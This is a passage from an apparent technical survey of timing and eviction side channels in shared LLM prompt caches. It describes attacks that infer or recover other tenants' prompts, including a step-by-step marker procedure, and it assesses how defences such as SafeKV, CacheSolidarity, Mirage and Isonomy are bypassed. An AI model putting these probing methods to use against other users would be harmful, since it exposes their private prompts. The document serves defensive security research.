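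If the timer starts when the cache entry is created, a hit doesn't restart it, so B can probe until the text disappears and work out when it was cached, as under FIFO. This estimate is more exact than under FIFO because the lifetime doesn't vary with load.

A provider could make these dates less precise by choosing each entry's lifetime at random, for instance between five and ten minutes. The choice wouldn't depend on load, so markers would still reveal nothing about other tenants. To guarantee that everything fits, the server would need enough memory for the longest lifetimes.

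### DNS caches as a precedent

Researchers have studied this kind of dating in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. Computers usually ask a resolver, a server that looks up the address and caches it for other users. The owner of the name sets a time to live (TTL) for each answer. The resolver counts down the TTL from when it stores the answer, like a cache whose timer starts when an entry is created.

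In *Trufflehunter*, Randall, Liu and colleagues (2020) used these timers to estimate how many people use rare and sensitive applications. They sent queries with a flag that tells the resolver not to look up names it hasn't cached. If the name was cached, the reply contained the address and the remaining TTL. With a TTL of 600 seconds, a reply showing 573 means the resolver stored the answer 27 seconds earlier, give or take one second. An LLM service that reported the remaining lifetime of a cached prompt would give B the same information in a single probe.

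The timers also helped distinguish one cache from another. Large public resolvers run many caches, and a query reaches only one of them. If two replies arrive 10 seconds apart and the remaining TTL has fallen by 10, they probably came from the same cache. If it has changed by a different amount, they probably came from separate caches. Each person's own device also caches the answer, so one person normally fills at most one of the resolver's caches per TTL. The number of filled caches is therefore a lower bound on the number of recent users.

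Even this method sometimes changes the caches it measures. Google's resolver created new copies when the researchers queried it, so they sent only five queries a minute and discarded copies whose times matched their queries. In controlled tests, the estimated number of filled caches ranged from 10% too high to 50% too low, except at one location, where the error was 75%. The researchers found that some of the most worrying stalkerware, which lets someone secretly monitor another person's phone, had at least several thousand users at the same time. They also found that services that write students' assignments for money had less traffic in summer.

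How much this reveals about an individual depends on how many people share the cache. APNIC's *New tool to sniff out DNS usage* (2021) contrasts a home router, where a cached name points to one household, with a public resolver, which has too many users to identify. An LLM cache that serves one small company is closer to the home router. If only two people use the cache and one of them gets a hit on text they haven't sent, they know the other person sent it, and they can tell when from the timer.

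### Eviction under load also defeats probes

Evictions can reveal information, but they also destroy it, because a probe can't detect a text that the server has already removed. Sun and Xiao measured how often this happened in their tests with queued requests. The table shows the results for their most heavily loaded settings.

| Model, GPU and load | Probes that missed a text the victim had sent | Advantage |
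|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, L40S, three quarters of capacity | 2% to 32% | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| 8 billion parameters, H100, half of capacity | 15% and 23% | 0.85 and 0.66 |
| 70 billion parameters, two GPUs, half of capacity | 37% to 54% | 0.44 and 0.46 |

In the first row, losses were highest when the cache was 94% full. The advantage was also lowest when the cache was fullest, rather than when the most requests arrived. SGLang had kept the text in only 3% to 17% of trials when its memory was nearly full.

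The observer can't distinguish an evicted text from one that the victim never sent, so if the text is still cached with probability $q$, the observer's advantage can't exceed $q$, however precise the timing. Timing rarely caused errors in the tests on the L40S. The observer was right in 1,919 of the 1,931 trials in which the text was still cached and the logs showed no interference from other requests.

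Guaranteed retention raises $q$ to 1, so a shared text is still cached when the observer looks for it. The guarantee stops a tenant from measuring others' load through evictions, but it also helps an attacker like PromptPeek's. That attacker needs time to recover a prompt and would no longer have to use wrong guesses to check whether the prompt was still cached.

Relying on evictions for protection would be a mistake, though. They hurt the owner of a text as much as the observer, because the owner's next request misses too. Part of the pressure came from the attack itself. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the observer's own requests added 60,000 to 80,000 tokens, and an attack that added fewer would evict less. In an analysis after the tests at three quarters of capacity, Sun and Xiao also found that an observer who probed only when their previous long request had finished quickly would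 have reached an advantage of 0.98 to 1.00.

A long lifetime gives the observer more opportunities to probe when the server is less busy. If entries last five minutes, the observer has to probe while the server is probably about as busy as when the victim used it. If they last twelve hours, the observer can probe at night for a text that someone sent on a busy afternoon.

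## Designs that keep one cache shared by all tenants

If each tenant has a separate salt or quota, the server can't reuse cached work when several tenants send the same text. Four recent designs keep one cache for all tenants and try to stop them from learning about each other through it. SafeKV and CacheSolidarity restrict which entries tenants can share. Mirage and Isonomy let tenants share all entries and delay some answers so that a hit looks like a miss. All four mainly address response times. A hit in a shared cache also changes what the server evicts, and an observer may be able to detect that change even when they can't learn anything from response times.

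### Sharing only text judged harmless

SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, marks every new block as private, so only the user who created it can reuse it. In the background, fixed rules then look for patterns such as email addresses and ID numbers, a small language model screens for less obvious private details, and a large model classifies the uncertain cases. If the text passes, the block becomes shareable. SafeKV also monitors how users reuse shareable blocks, and makes a block private again if the pattern looks like probing. Compared with separate caches for each user, SafeKV cut the added TTFT by up to 40.58% and raised throughput by a factor of up to 2.66.

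SafeKV's protection depends on its classifier. When Yan and Zhang ran the Early Bird attack against SafeKV, the attack still succeeded for 2.0% of targets on their smallest model, compared with 6.2% without a defence, because the classifier had misclassified some sensitive text as public.

Sharing harmless text can also reveal a private question. Sun and Xiao tested an application that searches 48 Wikipedia articles and adds the best-matching passages to the user's prompt. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question tried to tell which of four passages the application had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time on a server at half capacity. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each passage is public, so even a perfect classifier would probably let users share it in the cache.

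SafeKV evicts private and shareable blocks under one set of rules that account for whether a block is private and how useful it is for reuse, partly so that private text isn't evicted unfairly. But all tenants still compete for the same memory, so they can estimate each other's activity from their own markers, as they can with salts.

### Flagging text that several users share

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) restricts sharing without judging the content. It stores a flag with each block, along with the block's owner, meaning the user who first wrote it. When a different user's prompt matches some of the owner's blocks, the system sets the flag on the last matching block. After that, users can continue past the flagged block only into blocks they own.

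Suppose three users send the same template with different names. User 1's prompt creates the blocks for the template and the first name. User 2's prompt reuses the template, so the system flags the template's last block and stores the second name separately. User 3 can still reuse the template but gets no further cache hits, even after guessing user 1's name correctly. Users 1 and 2 can still reuse their own prompts in full.

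Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with a separate cache for each user. Part of this gain can come from a component that turns the protection off when the TTFTs of hits and misses overlap too much to tell apart. This is risky because requests queued behind a probe can still reveal a hit, as they did in Sun and Xiao's test.

The guarantee has two exceptions. The system can't protect the first block of a prompt, because there is no earlier block to flag, or a text the first time another user reuses it. Pennas and colleagues consider both cases rare. In four collections of prompts, at most 1.35% of prompts had private details in the first block, and a language model guessed private details on its first attempt in 1.5% to 5.0% of prompts. But an attacker who already has a text and wants to know whether someone sent it needs only one attempt. Sun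 and Xiao detected such first hits with an advantage of about 0.98.

The flags also leak information. Suppose an attacker's first account sends a document followed by a long text of its own. If the victim then sends the document with a question, the system flags the document's last block. The attacker then sends the first account's prompt again from a second account. If the block is flagged, the cache hits stop at the end of the document and the server has to recompute the long text. If the victim sent something else, the whole prompt hits the cache. Sun and Xiao read flags in three ways, with advantages of 0.97 to 0.98.

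Eviction caused a further problem. When vLLM evicts a block, it clears the block's key and uses the memory for new text, but CacheSolidarity's public code left the old flag in place, which stopped hits on unrelated text. As the server ran, tenants lost most of their shared hits, and the advantage of probes covering several blocks fell to between 0.22 and 0.46. This loss of sharing was accidental, not a defence, and an attacker could still detect a single-block hit with an advantage of 0.977. Sun and Xiao fixed the code with a one-line change, and the advantages of about 0.98 are for the fixed version.

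With that fix, though, evicting a block also erases its flag. The Early Bird attacker flushes the cache before every reading, so each probe is again a first reuse, which CacheSolidarity doesn't protect. Under the system's rules, the flags would do little against an attacker who can flush that often.

### Where a hit's saving becomes visible

Sun and Xiao argue in *Where the Savings Go* that delaying one answer is not enough to hide a cache hit. A hit saves GPU time and memory, and they list four ways tenants can notice these savings, without claiming the list is complete.

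| What the saving affects | What changes | What a tenant can observe |
|---|---|---|
| The request that hits | It finishes sooner and may cost less | Its own response time and bill |
| Requests queued behind it | They start and finish sooner | The response times of later requests |
| Shared records and memory | Other entries stay cached longer, and a defence's flags may change | Whether its own entries are still cached, and the effects of flags |
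| The GPU | It idles briefly and then runs faster | The response times of later requests |

When a request hits the cache, every request waiting behind it finishes earlier by the full time saved, so the total saving is large. On an idle vLLM server, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

Even a single block can have a large effect on timing. The server works in steps, each with room for 2,048 tokens in these tests. If the attacker's requests exactly fill the steps, the 16 extra tokens from a miss push the end of each request into the next step. After a miss, seven of the eight requests behind the probe finished about 160 milliseconds later than after a hit. An observer could detect the hit from their timing with an advantage of 0.987, compared with 0.07 from the probe's own TTFT.

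A defence that delays only the request that hits the cache leaves this signal in place. Sun and Xiao measured attacker advantages of 0.96 to 0.99 against an ideal version of such a defence on vLLM and SGLang. Random delays on every response would have to be very long to hide the signal. The 20 milliseconds of noise that Addagada's KVGov adds barely affected the readings for texts of 1,024 tokens or more. To reduce the advantage to 0.1, the average delay had to be 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, which is 9 to 16 times as long as the time the hit saved the queued requests.

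### What a hit changes in the eviction queue

The travel assistant's pool of 40,000 blocks illustrates the memory saving. Suppose a probe begins with a text of 1,024 tokens, or 64 blocks. If it misses, the server evicts the 64 oldest idle blocks to make room. If it hits, those idle blocks stay in the cache and, with other tenants writing 100 blocks a second, last another 0.64 seconds.

Only entries older than the victim's text gain this time before eviction. Newer entries move 64 places closer to eviction whether the probe hits or misses. To detect the hit from a marker, an observer must therefore write the marker before the victim sends the text.

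On a quiet server, the observer could proceed like this:

1. The observer writes a marker of 64 blocks.
2. The victim sends either the text that interests the observer or a different text of the same length.
3. The observer writes filler until the marker is next in line for eviction.
4. The observer sends the probe and ignores its response time.
5. The observer requests the marker again.

The marker is still cached if the probe hit, except for a block or two that the server needed for the end of the probe and its answer, but it is gone if the probe missed. Delaying the probe's answer doesn't hide this difference.

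The filler takes about 45 seconds of GPU time, and the observer has to know the pool's size, which they can learn from earlier markers. The method needs a server with almost no other traffic. At 100 blocks a second, the eviction age typically varies by about 22 seconds, which hides a difference of 0.64 seconds. A hit on 32,000 tokens would make a difference of 20 seconds, so an observer might detect a very long text by taking repeated readings. Like the earlier marker calculations, this procedure is based on vLLM's documented eviction order rather than on a test.

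B can also use a simpler method that doesn't need a quiet server. As in the travel-assistant example, B can send a text, wait longer than the eviction age and send it again. A fast answer means that another tenant renewed the entry in the meantime, even if the server delayed that tenant's answer to hide the hit.

A defence that hides only hits on other tenants' text won't delay B's second answer, because B wrote the entry. To prevent the leak, the server must record when each tenant last used each text and treat B's request as a miss once B's own last use is too old, even if the text is still in memory.

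### Why any visible benefit is a signal

If a service leaks nothing, a tenant can't tell from what it observes whether another tenant has sent a given text. Sun and Xiao prove that tenants within ordinary rate limits then gain nothing from text that other accounts wrote. A tenant can observe a faster answer, a lower bill, or its own entries staying in the cache longer. If it gets one of these benefits only when someone else has sent the text, the benefit reveals that someone did.

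If the service may leak a little, the gain can be at most proportional to the leakage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest advantage that an observer can have for one text, and let $k$ be the number of other accounts that send or hold the text. Now replace the text with unrelated text in one of these accounts after another. Each replacement changes the probability of anything the tenant might observe by at most $\varepsilon$. If a benefit varies over a range $R$, its average therefore changes by at most

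$$R \, k \, \varepsilon.$$

For example, suppose the TTFT always lies between 0 and 2 seconds and the service allows an advantage of 0.01. If one other account has sent a text, sharing it can shorten a tenant's average TTFT by at most 20 milliseconds. If 100 accounts have sent it, the limit is 2 seconds, which is no restriction. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a service in which sharing a popular system prompt saves everyone time and reveals little about any one account, but it doesn't show how to build one. If the service allows no leakage, sharing can't shorten a tenant's average TTFT, however many accounts have sent the text, and only the provider can benefit.

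### The lockstep replica

Sun and Xiao also show how a provider could keep the saving without leaking anything. The server runs a simulated copy of its scheduler, called a lockstep replica, which receives the same requests but treats every hit on another tenant's text as a miss. The replica doesn't run the model. It only works out which requests would share each step, how long the step would last and which blocks would be in the cache. For each step, the real engine then does the following:

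1. It runs the requests that the replica has chosen.
2. It skips any tokens that it can take from other tenants' blocks.
3. It waits until the replica's step would have ended.
4. It releases the answers, usage data and bills that the replica would have produced.

The engine must keep every block that the replica's cache holds. If A and B send the same 1,024-token text, the replica stores it twice, in 128 blocks, but the engine needs only 64. The engine therefore has room for 64 blocks that the replica has already evicted. If a tenant requests one of those blocks, the engine must respond as slowly as it would for a miss and bill the request as a miss, so that the tenant can't tell whether the engine still has a copy.

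This also prevents the leak through renewal. In the replica's cache, A's request stores a separate copy for A and doesn't renew B's, so B's copy disappears after 400 seconds whatever A does. Tenants can still use markers to measure how much others write, because all tenants share the replica's cache space and its single eviction queue. The construction hides what content tenants have in common, but otherwise leaks as much as salts do.

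The proof covers a single instance of the model and requires several conditions:

- The provider knows an upper limit for how long each step can take.
- The server can release answers at exact times.
- An answer doesn't depend on which other requests run in the same step. This needs special GPU code, which vLLM 0.26 lacks.

The main drawback is the added waiting. The provider can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to make every step that might contain a hit last as long as that work might have taken, even when there is no hit. A hit of 1,024 tokens saves 68 milliseconds once, but the waiting adds up over many steps. In Sun and Xiao's illustration for a fully loaded server, it cancels that saving within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how well the provider can predict the length of a step.

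In return, the provider gets idle GPU time, which it can use to save energy or run its own jobs. The idle time can also reveal cache hits, because a GPU runs faster after a pause. In a small benchmark that released results as soon as they were ready, this speedup alone revealed a hit with an advantage of 0.98. The provider would also have to hold the GPU's clock speed constant.

### Mirage: delays after repeated guesses

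Mirage for KV caches (Yan and Zhang, November 2026) allows some leakage but is designed to keep it too small to recover a prompt. An attacker recovering unknown text has to try many continuations of the same prefix, so Mirage counts how many different continuations each user sends after a sensitive prefix. The first gets a response at normal speed, but a second soon afterwards locks down that prefix for that user. The count decays gradually, taking about 138 seconds to fall from two to one.

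During a lockdown, the gateway delays answers for both cache hits and misses, so that the first token takes at least as long as it did in about 97% of recent misses. It delays all later tokens by the same amount, since they would otherwise arrive in a burst. If several guesses arrive together, it releases their answers in random order, which removes the signal that PromptPeek and OptiLeak use. The GPU still reuses the cache at full speed.

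The table shows how often three attacks succeeded on SGLang with a 14-billion-parameter model. InputSnatch recovers a patient's name and medical condition from a known template.

| Attack | No defence | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Early Bird | 92.4% | 0.2% |
| InputSnatch | 59.4% | 0.4% |
| OptiLeak | 68.8% | 0% |

For public text, Mirage's median time to first token was within 1.5% of the unprotected server's, while separate caches raised it by about 45%. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, a user's single request for a sensitive text took 150 milliseconds to answer, compared with 418 milliseconds during an attack.

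One free guess is enough to check whether another tenant has sent a known document, though it helps little in recovering an unknown paragraph. Each logged-in user has a separate count, so an attacker with several accounts gets several free guesses. A hit also still saves GPU time, which shortens the wait for requests queued behind it, and Sun and Xiao's attack can detect that without looking at the delayed answer.

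Mirage handles flushing better than CacheSolidarity does. It keeps its counts outside the cache, so clearing the cache doesn't reset them. But Yan and Zhang also rely on eviction to stop attackers who wait between guesses until the count has faded. If evictions happen at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the victim's text survives $k$ guesses that are $\Delta t$ seconds apart with probability

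$$e^{-\lambda k \Delta t}.$$

With an average lifetime of 400 seconds and ten guesses 138 seconds apart, this is about 3%. The estimate fails if the victim keeps using the text, and in SGLang a correct guess may also renew the rest of the victim's prompt. The estimate also fails if the provider guarantees to keep the text for hours. A twelve-hour guarantee would leave time for more than 300 guesses at that interval.

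Yan and Zhang's security bound covers the timing of a probe's own answer but not which other entries stay in the cache. Mirage leaves the engine's cache unchanged, so a hit during a lockdown still keeps other entries from being evicted. On a quiet server, the marker procedure should therefore reveal the hit despite the delay.

### Isonomy: hiding every hit from the first one

Isonomy, which Sun and Xiao presented in November 2026, hides every cache hit on text from outside a request's sharing group, so even an attacker's first guess doesn't reveal such a hit. By default each request is its own group, which hides hits even between two requests from the same account. An application can enable visible sharing, for instance within one conversation.

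To hide a hit, Isonomy estimates when the request's "miss twin", the same request arriving at the same moment but without the hidden hit, would have been ready. On a cluster, the twin might have run on a different instance, because routers tend to send a request to the instance that already holds the beginning of its prompt. The gateway therefore chooses the twin's instance without using hidden text, and times the answer based on that instance's queue. This choice matters most when the queues differ. In a test where a nearly idle instance had just rejoined the cluster, a version that placed the twin on the wrong instance leaked with an advantage of about 0.4, while probes detected nothing when the placement was correct.

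Isonomy has two ways to time the answer. In prediction mode, it calculates how long each of the twin's steps would have taken and adds a random margin. It releases the first token at that time or when the token is ready, whichever is later. Requests without a hit follow the same rule. In execution mode, a virtual request takes up the room in the queue that the skipped tokens would have needed. The server fills that room with other waiting requests if they fit, and fills the rest with dummy tokens. It releases the real answer once the virtual request has finished.

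Sun and Xiao report an advantage of at most 0.07 in both modes, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. The highest estimate, for texts of 16,384 tokens, came from only 229 probes of each kind and had an upper bound of 0.175. The evidence is stronger for texts of 7,168 tokens, where thousands of probes gave no estimate above 0.003.

They also tested CacheSolidarity and replayed Mirage's delays on recorded data. The next table gives upper bounds on the advantage of a single probe for a 7,168-token text on two busy instances.

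| Defence | First probe | Later probes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | same |
| CacheSolidarity | 0.262 | 0.052 |
| Mirage | 0.257 | 0.029 |
| Isonomy, prediction mode | 0.021 | same |
| Isonomy, execution mode | 0.020 | same |

CacheSolidarity and Mirage work well once they have reacted, but their first probes leak almost as much as on an unprotected server.

At full load, prediction mode kept 98.4% of the unprotected throughput, compared with 94.5% for a separate cache per account. When more of the reuse was between accounts, prediction mode kept 97.7% and separate caches kept 80.2%. Individual users still lose some speed, because hits waited an average of 340 milliseconds and misses waited 19 milliseconds. By default, hits on a user's own earlier messages also wait.

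Execution mode kept only 48% of the throughput in the first of these workloads, because 39% of the tokens the server computed were dummies. In a run where each conversation was a sharing group, dummies fell to 4% and throughput matched the unprotected server's.

### Isonomy's answer on saved time and eviction

Isonomy delays only the request that hits the cache, so other requests still benefit from the GPU time the hit saves. *Where the Savings Go* shows that an attacker can exploit this on a small server. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao reply that hiding the request's own timing may be enough on large services, because clients can't detect the work done for others. They base this on their load-visibility tests of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs. If a hit is no easier to detect than the long prompts in their main runs, the results imply that the advantage from another request's timing is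 at most 0.074.

This is compatible with the theorem about visible benefits. Isonomy's higher throughput shortens the queues for everyone, so tenants gain from sharing, and some information must leak. But the gain comes from many hits by many accounts, and each hit may change another tenant's response times too little to detect. A provider with a few machines can't count on the changes being that small and would have to run the test on its own cluster.

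This argument mostly doesn't cover evictions. Sun and Xiao define load as the amount of work, the order of the queue and the routing of requests, and their API tests didn't check for evictions. Isonomy's list of channels also doesn't include the eviction of a tenant's own entries.

Isonomy's default setting nevertheless closes the eviction channel for direct observers. It treats every request as its own group, so a tenant that requests its own marker gets the timing and usage data of a miss whether or not the marker is still cached. The tenant therefore can't use the marker to detect evictions.

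With sharing groups, an attacker can read markers again by putting their own requests in one group, writing a marker and checking later whether it still hits. A hidden hit saves as much memory as any other hit, even in execution mode, because the server keeps blocks with dummy tokens out of the cache. On Isonomy's test cluster, each instance had room for 147,200 tokens, or 9,200 blocks, so a hidden hit of 7,168 tokens saves 448 blocks, nearly 5% of the pool. Unless the gateway records when each group last used a block, a hidden hit by one group can also renew another group's copy of the same text, keeping it in the cache beyond its normal lifetime, and the second group can see that it is still there.
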